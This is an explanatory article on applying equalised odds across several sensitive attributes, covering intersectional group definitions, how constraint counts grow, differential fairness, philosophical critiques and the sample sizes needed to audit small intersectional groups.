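# Equalised odds with several sensitive attributes: group definitions, constraint counts and optimisation

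## What does equalised odds require, and why is checking one attribute at a time not enough?

Equalised odds is a fairness criterion for classifiers, programs that sort people into classes such as "approve" and "refuse". It requires a classifier to make errors at the same rates in every group of people. Hardt, Price and Srebro introduced it in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016), with decisions about credit, employment, education and criminal justice in mind. Most researchers since then have applied it to a single characteristic with two values, such as sex. But everyone belongs to several groups at once, and a classifier can have equal error rates for men and women, and equal rates for Black and white people, while refusing every Black woman.

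### The two rates

In binary classification each person has a true label Y, either 1 or 0, and the classifier produces a prediction Ŷ (read "Y-hat"), also 1 or 0. For a lender, Y = 1 could mean that an applicant would repay, and Ŷ = 1 that the application succeeds. A further variable, A, holds the sensitive attribute: a characteristic, such as sex or race, on which unequal treatment is a concern. Suppose that 1,000 men and 500 women apply for a loan, with the results below. (Real lenders rarely learn what the people they refused would have done; the example assumes that somebody knows.)

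| | Would repay (Y = 1) | Approved among these | TPR | Would default (Y = 0) | Approved among these | FPR | Approved overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 800 | 640 | 80% | 200 | 40 | 20% | 68% |
| Women | 300 | 210 | 70% | 200 | 20 | 10% | 46% |

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with a positive true label whom the classifier marks positive, which for men is 640 out of 800. The false positive rate (FPR) is the same share among people with a negative true label, which for men is 40 out of 200. Whether a false positive hurts the person depends on the setting. Here it means a loan that the applicant will fail to repay, and the lender bears much of the cost. In a model that predicts reoffending, it means a high-risk mark for someone who would not have reoffended.

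### The definition and its neighbours

Hardt and colleagues define equalised odds as a statement about independence: Ŷ and A are independent conditional on Y, or in symbols Ŷ ⊥ A | Y. Among people with the same true label, knowing someone's group gives no further help in guessing the decision. Written out, for every group a, every label y and every prediction ŷ,

P(Ŷ = ŷ | A = a, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = ŷ | Y = y).

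Because Ŷ has only two values, the probability of a 0 is one minus the probability of a 1, so it is enough to check ŷ = 1. That leaves one condition for each value of y:

- for y = 1, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) is the same for every a, which is equality of TPR;
- for y = 0, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 0) is the same for every a, which is equality of FPR.

The converse also holds. The overall TPR is a weighted average of the groups' TPRs, so if all groups have the same TPR, the overall TPR equals it, and independence follows. The same is true for FPR.

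The lender in the table fails both requirements. To meet them without changing the men's results, it would have to approve 240 of the 300 women who would repay and raise its approvals among the 200 women who would default to 40. It could instead close the gap among defaulters by approving fewer of the men. Either way, equalised odds constrains decisions about people with negative labels.

Equal opportunity drops this constraint and equalises only the TPR. Hardt and colleagues offer it for cases where Y = 1 is the advantaged outcome. In lending, for example, people who would pay back a loan should have the same chance of getting one, whatever happens to those who would default. Approving 240 of the 300 creditworthy women would satisfy equal opportunity.

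Demographic parity doesn't use the true label. It requires the rate of positive predictions, P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a), to be the same for every group a. In the table, these rates are 68% and 46%. A lender could meet this requirement by approving 400 men, all of whom would repay, and 200 women, all of whom would default. Both groups then have an approval rate of 40%, but the TPR is 50% for men and zero for women. Hardt and colleagues point out that something like this can happen without malice, when there is little training data on one group and the classifier selects its members more or less at random.

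Their other objection to demographic parity is that it can rule out the perfect predictor, Ŷ = Y. This classifier approves everyone who would repay and nobody else, so its TPR is 100% and its FPR is 0% in every group, and it always satisfies equalised odds. Its approval rate in each group is the share of people who would repay. In the example, that is 80% of the men and 60% of the women, so the classifier violates demographic parity. A perfect predictor satisfies both criteria only when the groups have equal shares of positive labels.

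The choice of criterion can be expensive. Hardt and colleagues compared the criteria on 301,536 US credit scores from 2003, with race as the sensitive attribute. They assumed that a lender profits from a loan when the borrower has at least an 82% chance of not defaulting. A single cut-off for everyone earned 99.3% of the maximum profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalised odds 80.2% and demographic parity 69.8%. Equalised odds cost more than equal opportunity because the scores were less accurate for minority groups than for white people, and the lender had to give up accuracy for other groups to match the group with the least accurate scores. The exact percentages are specific to this credit score and the assumed costs, but the reason for the gap applies more generally.

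All of this depends on Y, which in practice is the recorded outcome. If clerks had wrongly entered 30 of the 300 creditworthy women as defaulters, a classifier that judged every applicant correctly would show an FPR of 13% for women (30 out of 230) and 0% for men, and so would fail equalised odds. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) gives the general argument, along with conditions under which equal opportunity still leads to the right classifier. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows, in theory and in experiments, that enforcing parity on labels with group-dependent errors can do harm.

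Even with perfect labels, the result of an equalised odds check needs interpretation. An auditor can run the check on three columns of data (Y, Ŷ and A) without knowing how the classifier works. This is a large practical advantage, but different mechanisms can produce the same three columns. Hardt and colleagues constructed two imaginary cases to show this. In one, the most accurate score combines a person's record with their group membership, which looks like profiling. In the other, the most accurate score is a single feature, such as wealth, that differs between the groups and directly determines the chance of repayment. The joint statistics of score, label and group are identical in both cases, so no test on those variables can distinguish them. Hardt and colleagues therefore treat a violation as a reason to look closer, and do not treat a pass as proof of fairness.

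### Letting A stand for several attributes

Hardt and colleagues state that their 2016 definition covers attributes "taking values in any space", though they concentrate on the binary case because it contains the main conceptual difficulties. So A can be a vector, such as (sex, race, age band). Each value of the vector defines an intersectional group, such as Black women over 60, whereas one value of a single attribute defines a marginal group, such as all women.

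Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies (2021), in *FairBalance*, write the condition out for this case. For every pair of combinations aᵢ and aⱼ, and for y = 0 and y = 1,

P(Ŷ = 1 | A = aᵢ, Y = y) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = aⱼ, Y = y).

With two values each for sex and race, the condition compares four groups. In *MIFair*, Monnier, George and colleagues (2026) expressed the same 2016 criterion using mutual information, which measures how much information one variable gives about another and is zero exactly when the two are independent. Equalised odds then requires zero mutual information between the vector A and the prediction Ŷ, both among people with Y = 1 and among people with Y = 0.

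Equalised odds becomes harder to measure and optimise with several attributes. It needs a separate rate for each cell, meaning the people in one intersectional group who share one true label, and cells shrink as attributes are added. Hardt and colleagues could set sampling error aside because three binary variables give only eight probabilities, which a decent sample estimates well when the groups are reasonably balanced. That assumption fails with many attributes. *Intersectional Fairness via Mixed-Integer Optimization* (2026) warns against recoding every intersection as a new attribute and running the old one-attribute methods, since the number of intersections grows exponentially and each contains few people. Even two attributes can produce very small groups. In CelebA, a large set of face photographs, Monnier and colleagues found hundreds of times as many women tagged "non-chubby" as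 women tagged "chubby".

### Black men and white women

Given these difficulties, it is tempting to check sex, then race, then age, and stop there. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, show with two binary attributes how badly this can go. Race and sex are independent in their imaginary population, and each splits it in half. The true labels are coin flips, unrelated to anything else. The classifier accepts a person if and only if that person is a Black man or a white woman. Take 400 people, 100 in each intersectional group, with positive labels for exactly half of each:

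| Group | Y = 1 | Accepted | TPR | Y = 0 | Accepted | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| White women | 50 | 50 | 100% | 50 | 50 | 100% |
| Black women | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| White men | 50 | 0 | 0% | 50 | 0 | 0% |
| All men | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All women | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
| All Black people | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |
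| All white people | 100 | 50 | 50% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

An auditor who looks at sex alone finds equal TPRs and equal FPRs, and so does an auditor who looks at race alone. Demographic parity holds on each attribute too, at 50%. Across the four intersections, however, every rate is either 0% or 100%, and no violation could be larger. Yu and colleagues measure one part of the violation as the highest TPR in any group minus the lowest. That measure is zero for sex, zero for race, and 100 percentage points for the two together. (Readers who go to the original should know that Kearns and colleagues use "equal opportunity" for equal false positive rates, where Hardt and colleagues mean equal true positive rates.)

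Separate checks on sex and race can miss differences between the groups formed by combining them. Let BM, BW, WM and WW be the TPRs of Black men, Black women, white men and white women, and suppose each group has the same number of people with positive labels. Equality between men and women then means BM + WM = BW + WW, and equality between Black and white people means BM + BW = WM + WW. Adding the equations gives BM = WW, and subtracting them gives WM = BW. The checks therefore require equal TPRs within each of these pairs, but they don't limit the gap between the pairs. A lender with a TPR of 90% for Black men and white women and 70% for everyone else would have a TPR of 80% for each of men, women, Black applicants and white applicants.

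If every intersectional group has the same rate, every marginal group has that rate too, because a marginal group's rate is a weighted average of the rates of the intersectional groups it contains. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* (2020) proves this for a broad family of fairness measures. It also gives a counterexample to the converse for demographic parity, with a more realistic structure than the coin-flip labels.

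The example of Black men and white women depends on a useless classifier, since nothing can predict a coin flip. When a classifier is accurate, there is a limit to how far a group's TPR can fall below the average. If two equally large cells average a TPR of 95%, for example, neither can fall below 90%. But this limit is weaker for small groups. Suppose an intersectional group supplies at most 5% of the people with positive labels in each marginal group it belongs to. The classifier could reject every member of the intersectional group while every marginal TPR stayed at 95% or above. Groups this small are unlikely with two evenly split attributes but arise easily with four or five.

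Kearns and colleagues report that standard learning methods produced similar violations on real data. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* examines a model that reads chest X-rays, where a false positive for the label "no finding" means that a sick patient is classed as healthy. The FPR differed by around 20% between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40, and the gaps between intersectional groups were larger than those between marginal ones. Both groups of women numbered more than 25,000 in the dataset, so small samples are an unlikely explanation. A check on age alone would have found a disparity but understated its size.

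A hiring study is a closer parallel to the cancelling pattern. In *Measuring Gender and Racial Biases in Large Language Models* (An, Huang and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI's GPT-3.5 scored about 361,000 fictitious résumés from 0 to 100. The résumés had randomised qualifications and names that signalled race and gender. On average, Black candidates scored only 0.074 points below white candidates, a difference barely distinguishable from chance. But relative to white men, Black men scored 0.303 points lower, Black women 0.379 higher and white women 0.223 higher. The bonus for Black women more than cancelled the penalty for Black men, so with men and women weighted equally, Black candidates averaged 0.038 points above white men. White candidates averaged about 0.112 above white men because of the bonus for white women, and the difference between these averages almost exactly matches the 0.074 gap.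 With a hiring cut-off at 80 points, Black men were 1.4 percentage points less likely to get through than comparable white men, and Black women 1.7 points more likely.

These scores are for randomised résumés with no true label, so they don't directly measure TPR or FPR. An auditor who checked each attribute separately would still have noticed the advantage for women, but would probably have dismissed race as a factor. The researchers later repeated the test on five language models, all since superseded. VoxDev's *AI hiring tools exhibit complex gender and racial biases* (2025) reports that all five favoured women and most scored Black men lower than white men.

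## Which groups count, and how many constraints does each choice create?

Equalised odds requires error rates to match across groups, but whoever applies it must choose the groups. With sex and race alone, an auditor could list two, four or nine groups. A classifier that passes with one list can fail badly with another, as the example of Black men and white women showed. Each extra group also adds constraints to the training problem.

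### Four families of groups

*Fairness with Overlapping Groups* distinguishes four families. The last column gives their sizes for M attributes with two values each.

| Family | Groups for sex and race | Size in general | Size for M binary attributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| One attribute, the others ignored | Men, women | Number of values of that attribute | 2 |
| Each attribute separately | Men, women, Black people, white people | Sum of the numbers of values | 2M |
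| Full intersections | Black men, Black women, white men, white women | Product of the numbers of values | 2^M |
| Every combination of any subset of attributes | All of the above, and everyone | Product of (number of values + 1) | 3^M |

The count is 3^M because, for each of the M attributes, a group definition can require the first value, require the second, or leave the attribute open. Leaving every attribute open gives the whole population. *An Intersectional Definition of Fairness* (Foulds, Islam and colleagues, 2018) excludes this case, so its formula gives 3^M − 1.

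The families also differ in how much their groups overlap. Each person belongs to exactly one full intersection, but to M groups when each attribute is treated separately and to 2^M groups in the largest family. In that largest family, for instance, a Black woman belongs to the groups for Black women, women, Black people and everyone.

All these sizes depend on how each attribute is divided into values. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, build their groups from every combination of attribute values. They note that a person who is half white and half Black, or who is nonbinary, may not fit any one value, and that a continuous attribute such as age needs bands. Using eight age bands instead of four would double the number of intersections. Merging values reduces the number, but Ghosh and colleagues warn that combining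 several small minorities into one "protected" category can hide differences between them, much as checking only one attribute does.

### From groups to constraints

For a two-class classifier and K non-overlapping groups, equalised odds involves 2K rates, a TPR and an FPR for each group. To equalise one rate across all groups, it is enough to set the other K − 1 groups' rates equal to that of a reference group. Doing this for both rates gives 2(K − 1) equalities.

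Exact equality is often out of reach, so most methods allow a tolerance κ, such as five percentage points. Keeping a group's TPR within κ of the reference group's TPR takes two inequalities, one in each direction, so the count rises to 4(K − 1). Choi, Subramaniam and colleagues (2026) call this arrangement anchoring in *Fairness Aware Reward Optimization*, and use it to train reward models, which score a language model's answers during its training. The weakness of anchoring is that the tolerance applies only to differences from the reference group, so two other groups can be as much as 2κ apart. If the reference group has a TPR of 80% and κ is five points, one group may have a TPR of 75% and another 85%.

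Comparing every pair of groups directly avoids this. There are K(K − 1)/2 pairs and two rates, which gives K(K − 1) gaps, but enforcing a pairwise tolerance doesn't require a separate constraint for each gap. All K TPRs lie within κ of one another exactly when they all lie between t and t + κ for some number t. An optimiser that treats t as an unknown needs 2K inequalities for the TPRs, and the same method needs another 2K for the FPRs.

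The reference need not be one of the listed groups. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* compares each group with the whole population, again with one constraint for each direction. *Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026), which presents a recent method that still measures parity over intersectional groups, compares each group with everyone outside it and counts only the part of a gap that exceeds sampling noise. All these references give the same condition when exact equality is required, but different conditions when a tolerance is allowed. If a group contains a share w of the people with positive labels, the gap between its TPR and the overall TPR is (1 − w) times the gap between its TPR and everyone else's. For example, if a group contains half of those people and its TPR is ten percentage points from everyone else's, it is only five points from the overall TPR.

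The count also grows with the number of classes. With L classes, the classifier has L possible predictions for each true label. Their probabilities sum to one, so any L − 1 of them determine the last. Across L true labels and K − 1 comparisons with the reference, this gives L(L − 1)(K − 1) equalities, which reduces to 2(K − 1) when L = 2. Some multi-class measures appear to need fewer constraints because they omit part of equalised odds. For example, the ratio that Ghosh and colleagues call multi-class equalised odds compares how often each group receives each prediction without conditioning on the true label, so it tests a form of demographic parity.

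The next table applies these formulas to M binary attributes. Its last three columns concern the full intersections, where K = 2^M.

| M | Groups, each attribute separately | Groups, full intersections | Groups, any combination | Equalities | Inequalities with a tolerance | Pairwise gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 9 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 27 | 14 | 28 | 56 |
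| 4 | 8 | 16 | 81 | 30 | 60 | 240 |
| 5 | 10 | 32 | 243 | 62 | 124 | 992 |
| 6 | 12 | 64 | 729 | 126 | 252 | 4,032 |
| 7 | 14 | 128 | 2,187 | 254 | 508 | 16,256 |
| 8 | 16 | 256 | 6,561 | 510 | 1,020 | 65,280 |
| 9 | 18 | 512 | 19,683 | 1,022 | 2,044 | 261,632 |
| 10 | 20 | 1,024 | 59,049 | 2,046 | 4,092 | 1,047,552 |

Handling each attribute separately takes two equalities per binary attribute, so 20 of them for ten attributes, against 2,046 for the intersections.

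Real attributes often have more than two values. Suppose a lender records two sexes, five races, four age bands and whether an applicant has a disability. There are 2 × 5 × 4 × 2 = 80 full intersections, which make 160 cells and 2 × 79 = 158 equalities. A tolerance around a reference group turns these equalities into 316 inequalities, and comparing all pairs of groups would mean 6,320 gaps. If the lender had three possible outcomes and three corresponding true labels, there would be 474 equalities. Taken separately, the four attributes define 13 marginal groups and need only 2 × (1 + 4 + 3 + 1) = 18 equalities. Adding marital status with four values raises the number of equalities from 18 to 24 for separate attributes and from 158 to 638 for full intersections.

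As Choi and colleagues say, anchoring reduces the number of constraints from one that grows with the square of the number of groups to one that grows linearly. With ten binary attributes, this cuts the number from about a million to about two thousand. But "linear in the number of groups" can mislead, because M binary attributes create 2^M groups. Each new attribute therefore still roughly doubles the number of constraints, which passes a million by the nineteenth attribute. Anchoring lets a developer handle roughly twice as many attributes with the same number of constraints, but that number still grows exponentially with the number of attributes.

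### Why the full intersections are enough

The largest family has 3^M groups, but constraining the full intersections is enough. If these intersections all have equal rates, then any union of them has the same rates, by the averaging argument already used for the marginal groups.

Let G be a coarser group, such as all women, and let a run over the intersectional groups inside it. Then

TPR(G) = Σₐ P(a | G, Y = 1) × TPR(a).

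The weight P(a | G, Y = 1) is the share of G's positive-label members who belong to a. These weights are never negative and add up to one, so TPR(G) is a weighted average of the TPRs of the intersectional groups in G. If 60 creditworthy Black women have a TPR of 70% and 240 creditworthy white women have a TPR of 80%, the TPR for women is (42 + 192)/300 = 78%. If every intersectional group has the same TPR, G has it too, whatever the weights. The same holds for the FPR, with weights taken among people with Y = 0. An intersection with no positive-label members has no TPR, but its weight is zero, so it doesn't affect the average.

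A tolerance carries over in the same way. If the TPRs of all the intersections lie between 75% and 80%, so does every weighted average of them, and no two coarser groups can be more than five points apart. This holds even for groups that overlap, such as women and Black people. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* states the general condition: the measure of unfairness has to be quasiconvex, which means that its value for a mixture of groups never exceeds its value for the worst group in the mixture. (Readers of the proof should know that the appendix has "quasiconcave" where the inequality is the one for quasiconvex functions.)

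Some methods use a popular adjustment that multiplies each group's gap by the group's share of the population, so that noisy small groups matter less. Under this weighting, meeting a limit for every intersection no longer guarantees meeting it for their union. If ten intersections each hold 5% of the population and each have a rate ten points below average, every weighted gap is half a point, within a limit of one point. Their union holds half the population and is also ten points below average, so its weighted gap is five points. Foulds and colleagues point out that such a criterion therefore has to protect every coarser group explicitly. They also object that the weights discount minorities by design.

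Equal rates on the marginal groups leave the rates on the intersections largely unconstrained, so the converse of the result fails. For the lender with 80 intersections, equality on the full intersections means the 80 TPRs can only vary together. Separate equality for the four attributes imposes nine equations on the TPRs (half of the 18 equalities), which leaves them free to vary in 80 − 9 = 71 independent directions. Each rate must also stay between 0% and 100%, which limits how far the rates can vary but not the number of directions.

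An optimiser can reduce error by satisfying parity on each attribute separately while leaving the intersections unequal. *Fairness with Overlapping Groups* gives an example for demographic parity with three binary attributes, each of which splits the population in half and is associated with a higher chance of a positive label. The share of positive labels is 86.4% among people with all three attributes, 57.6% among those with two, 38.4% with one and 25.6% with none. Giving all eight intersections the same acceptance rate results in an error of at least 14.8%. Requiring parity only on each attribute separately allows an error of 10%, but one classifier that achieves this accepts 46.4% of the people with all three attributes and 65.6% of the people with none, reversing the order of their positive-label rates.

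Refusing one more person who has all three attributes moves all three totals in the right direction at once, and so does accepting one more person who has none. Any classifier that reaches the 10% minimum must therefore make all its corrections in these two groups. This case doesn't transfer directly to equalised odds, because a perfect predictor would satisfy equalised odds here without any correction. Still, it shows that meeting separate constraints with the fewest corrections can mean that every correction falls on people who have all of the attributes or none.

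### Differential fairness: limiting ratios

The same averaging argument supports a criterion that limits ratios where the constraints above limit differences. Foulds and colleagues call a decision process ε-differentially fair if, for every outcome y and every pair of intersectional groups sᵢ and sⱼ,

e^(−ε) ≤ P(outcome y | sᵢ) / P(outcome y | sⱼ) ≤ e^ε.

Foulds and colleagues started from the four-fifths rule in US employment regulation, under which a selection rate below 80% of the most favoured group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. That threshold corresponds to ε = 0.223, and perfect parity to ε = 0. They prove that a process with a given ε on the full intersections has the same ε, or a smaller one, on any subset of the attributes. The probability for a coarser group is an average of the probabilities for its parts. Averaging can't raise the highest probability or lower the lowest,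 so the ratio between them can't grow.

Their worked example is a university's admissions, with figures adapted from a well-known medical dataset.

| | Gender A admitted | Gender B admitted | Both genders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race 1 | 81 of 87 (93.1%) | 234 of 270 (86.7%) | 315 of 357 (88.2%) |
| Race 2 | 192 of 263 (73.0%) | 55 of 80 (68.8%) | 247 of 343 (72.0%) |
| Both races | 273 of 350 (78.0%) | 289 of 350 (82.6%) | |

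ε is 1.511 for gender and race together, 0.867 for race alone and 0.233 for gender alone. The value of 1.511 comes from the rejection rates. The university rejected 31.3% of gender B applicants of race 2 and 6.9% of gender A applicants of race 1, a ratio of about 4.5. The admission rates of the same two groups differ by a factor of only 1.35.

The table also shows Simpson's paradox. Within each race, gender A has the higher admission rate, but gender B has the higher rate overall, because most applicants of gender A belong to race 2. So the theorem limits the size of the gap between coarser groups but doesn't preserve its direction. The same is true of a tolerance on TPR or FPR. An auditor who finds a small gap in favour of women overall can't infer that women do better within each race.

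The original form of differential fairness compares outcomes, as demographic parity does. Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019) extended it to error rates in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*. Their version of equalised odds requires the ratio of any two groups' TPRs to lie between e^(−ε) and e^ε, and likewise for FPRs. They prove that this guarantee also holds for every subset of the attributes.

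Ratios and differences can lead to quite different conclusions about the same classifier. FPRs of 1% and 4% are three points apart, and so are TPRs of 80% and 83%, but ε is 1.39 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. The result also depends on which outcome is used in the ratio. For two classes, Morina and colleagues compare only the rates of positive predictions. TPRs of 95% and 99% then look almost identical, although the first group's creditworthy applicants are five times as likely to be wrongly refused. Checking every outcome, as the original rule requires, would reveal this disparity. Ghosh and colleagues report the lowest rate divided by the highest, which carries the same information as ε but is easier to read. For example, TPRs ranging from 50% to 94.4% give a ratio of 0.53.

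### What parity across intersections leaves out

The mathematics so far has taken the list of attributes as given, and the philosopher Youjin Kong thinks the problems start there. In *Are “Intersectionally Fair” AI Algorithms Really Fair to Women of Color?*, Kong (2022) makes three objections to defining intersectional fairness as parity of some statistic across subgroups.

The first concerns the meaning of "intersectionality", a term from Black feminist thought. Kimberlé Crenshaw, the legal scholar who coined it, used it to analyse how racism and sexism work together. Parity across subgroups deals with combinations of attributes and, in Kong's view, draws attention away from the structures that make those attributes matter. A face recognition system may do badly on Black women because its training data contain few of them, and the data may look like that because of who collected the images,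 who built the system and whose faces were treated as typical. Splitting the test results into smaller subgroups doesn't address these causes.

Kong's second objection is a dilemma about how many attributes to include. If developers include every attribute that might matter, the groups shrink towards single individuals. Thirty binary attributes define more than a billion groups, most of them with few members or none. If developers include fewer, they have to choose which groups deserve protection, and Kong argues that any such choice repeats the arbitrariness that intersectional methods were meant to cure. Kong rejects limiting the list to legally protected attributes because the law changes. Protection for sexual orientation and gender identity, for example, is fairly recent. The data also sometimes lack the necessary category. If an airport body scanner offers its operator only "male" and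 "female", nobody can calculate a separate false alarm rate for nonbinary passengers from its data.

The last objection is that parity may not be fair even where it holds. Kong imagines a graduate programme in philosophy with 30 white male applicants and three Black female applicants. Admitting a third of each group would satisfy demographic parity, but the programme would take ten white men and one Black woman in a field where Black women are already very rare. Kong argues that a fair process might have to give the Black women a higher chance of admission.

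The objection about where to stop adding attributes seems the strongest of the three against the constraint counts in this section. The formulas give the number of constraints for any list of attributes, but they can't establish that the list is the right one. The averaging proof covers every group coarser than the listed intersections, but not groups whose definition needs an unlisted attribute.

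A separate criticism is empirical. Legal scholars distinguish discrimination that adds up, where a Black woman suffers one disadvantage for her race and another for her sex, from discrimination that arises only from the combination. For approval rates or TPRs, one can measure the second kind as

(Black women − Black men) − (white women − white men),

which is zero when the effects simply add. Suppose two lenders have the following TPRs, with equal numbers of creditworthy people in each group.

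| | White men | White women | Black men | Black women | Gap by sex | Gap by race | Largest gap | Effect beyond the sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 80% | 70% | 70% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points | 0 |
| Lender 2 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 60% | 10 points | 10 points | 20 points | −20 points |

The second lender disadvantages only Black women. Yet both lenders have the same gaps by sex, by race and across the intersections, and the same ratio of the lowest rate to the highest, so they differ only in the final column.

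Kanubala and Valera (2025), in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, tested whether existing measures can distinguish the two kinds. They generated five sets of 10,000 artificial loan decisions: one without bias, one with bias on a single attribute, one with two biases that add, one with bias only for the combination of race and gender, and one with all of these biases. They scored each set on several measures, including the differential fairness ratios and a size-weighted subgroup measure. The scores were higher for the two additive biases than for the combination alone, and highest when both were present. Every measure also rose when they strengthened only the combined effect. The measures therefore respond to the combined effect, but a score alone doesn't identify which kind of discrimination produced it.

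In their experiment, Kanubala and Valera rescaled each measure so that its lowest value across the five datasets became 0 and its highest became 1. A score near zero on the unbiased data is therefore weak evidence that a measure gives no false alarms, since the lowest score becomes zero whatever its original value. The simulated bias applies only to Black women, as with the second lender, so it shifts the averages for women and for Black people. It therefore doesn't meet their definition of purely intersectional discrimination, which requires no difference between men and women overall, or between Black and white people overall. The pattern of Black men and white women fits that definition, and parity across intersections detects it. The finding that additive bias scores higher may also depend on how strong Kanubala and Valera made each bias.

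Four years before Kong's article, Foulds and colleagues made a case for parity that addresses some of her objections. They do start from structures of oppression. They reject the view that differences between groups in "merit" or "risk" are legitimate grounds for different outcomes, which they say treats society as a level playing field. If racism and poverty have lowered some students' grades, a model that predicts grades accurately reproduces that disadvantage. They assume that potential hardly differs between groups, which makes parity of outcomes the natural goal. They allow for exceptions, and where a legitimate factor explains part of a gap, such as the department to which students apply, they propose measuring parity within each department. They also say that their requirements leave room for legal, political and contextual judgement. Kong herself calls parity among subgroups "a step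 forward", and Kanubala and Valera consider the existing measures valuable if they are used alongside other methods.

This defence works better for demographic parity than for equalised odds, which measures errors against a recorded label that may already reflect the disadvantage. In the 1994 US census data that Morina and colleagues use, 30% of white men and 6% of Black women have a high income. A perfect predictor of income satisfies equalised odds on every intersection and reproduces this fivefold difference. Foulds and colleagues therefore regard criteria based on error rates as weaker from a civil rights perspective, but accept them where incorrect predictions are themselves the harm, as in computer vision. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classify faces by gender. Kong quotes their error rates as at most 0.3% for lighter-skinned men and between 20.8%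 and 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Nobody disputes the labels there, and equal error rates across the intersections would help the people the systems misclassify.

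## How much data do the intersections need?

Equalised odds constrains rates in the whole population, but an auditor can only estimate them from a sample. The precision of each estimate depends on how many people in the sample belong to the group and have the relevant true label, not on the size of the whole dataset. If a group makes up 1% of the population and a tenth of its members have positive labels, its TPR is estimated from about 0.1% of the data.

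*A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (Herlihy, Truong and colleagues, 2024) uses data on 5,000 diabetes patients. Of these, 2,689 were women and 620 were women over 80, but only six were Hispanic women over 80. Gender, age and ethnicity together defined 32 groups, of which eight had fewer than ten members and nearly half had fewer than 25. The model being evaluated predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. If one patient in ten returns, a group of six will have no returning patients more than half the time, which leaves its TPR undefined.

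### How many people a cell needs

If a cell's true TPR is p and the sample contains n people from that cell, the standard error of the observed TPR is

√(p(1 − p)/n).

With a TPR of 80% and 50 people, the standard error is 5.7 percentage points, so the observed rate will usually fall between 69% and 91%. Halving the error takes four times as many people. The squared standard error of a gap between two groups is the sum of the groups' squared standard errors, and the smaller group contributes most of it. If those 50 people are compared with 10,000 others who have the same TPR, the standard error of the gap is 5.7 points, almost the same as for the 50 alone.

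Woodworth, Gunasekar and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, turn this into a sample size for equalised odds as a whole. Their test computes the gap in TPR and the gap in FPR on a sample, and reports a violation if the larger of the two exceeds α/2. They prove that the test gives the right answer with probability above 1 − δ, both when the true gaps are zero and when the larger one is at least α, provided that

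n > 16 · log(32/δ) / (α² · P),

where n is the number of rows in the dataset, log is the natural logarithm and P is the smallest cell's share of the population. For true gaps between zero and α, the test may go either way.

If α = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and the smallest cell has 0.1% of the population, then log(32/0.05) is 6.46 and the numerator is 103.4. So n has to exceed 103.4/(0.01 × 0.001), or about 10.3 million rows. The smallest cell would then hold roughly 10,300 people.

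This many rows is sufficient, but fewer may be enough. For a TPR near 80% and a large comparison group, the standard error formula suggests that about 250 people in the smallest cell would keep sampling error within five points 95% of the time. That would take 250,000 rows, a fortieth of the bound. But more groups would raise the bound, because Woodworth and colleagues prove their result for a single attribute with two values, which has only four cells. Extending the same argument to K groups would replace the 32 with roughly 16 × K. For the 80 intersections of the lender in the previous section, this raises the requirement by a little over half.

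The number of groups therefore affects the amount of data needed much more through P than through the logarithm. Ten binary attributes and a binary label define 2,048 cells, so the smallest holds at most 0.05% of the population, and far less in real data. Woodworth and colleagues point out that no method can remove the dependence on P, because estimating a rare cell's rate requires observing enough people from it.

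The bound also assumes that the classifier was fixed before anyone looked at the sample. Training under fairness constraints selects a classifier whose gaps are small on the training data, but its true gaps can be larger. Woodworth and colleagues show that this difference can grow with the complexity of the model class. Correcting the trained classifier on fresh data removes the dependence on complexity.

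### Why a sample rarely shows exact equality

With two people in one cell and three in another, the first cell's TPR can be 0, 1/2 or 1 and the second's can be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1, so the rates can match only at 0 or 1. Woodworth and colleagues observe that a classifier required to equalise rates exactly on such a sample would have to be either perfect or trivial, accepting everyone or no one.

Larger cells don't necessarily make it easier to equalise rates exactly. Cells of 49 and 50 people can have equal rates only at 0% and 100%, and cells of 48 and 50 only at 0%, 50% and 100%. A classifier that makes some decisions at random can equalise the expected rates, but the rates it actually produces will still differ. Even an exact match in the sample would almost certainly not carry over to the population. The tolerance that most methods allow therefore has to be larger than the sampling error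 in the smallest cell.

### The largest gap is biased upwards

Auditors often summarise the differences among many groups as the highest observed rate minus the lowest. Each observed rate is about as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest tends to be an overestimate and the lowest an underestimate. Both errors widen the difference, so it tends to overstate the true gap.

Suppose a classifier has a true TPR of 80% in every group, and the sample contains 1,600 people with positive labels. The table shows the largest TPR gap an auditor should expect to find, under the normal approximation, after dividing these people into groups of equal size.

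| Groups | People with positive labels in each | Standard error of each TPR | Expected largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 1.4 points | 1.6 points |
| 4 | 400 | 2.0 points | 4.1 points |
| 8 | 200 | 2.8 points | 8.1 points |
| 16 | 100 | 4.0 points | 14.1 points |
| 32 | 50 | 5.7 points | 23.4 points |

With 32 groups, the lowest observed TPR is typically around 68% and the highest around 91%, even though the classifier treats all the groups identically. An auditor who compared the first row with the last would conclude that the disparity is mostly intersectional.

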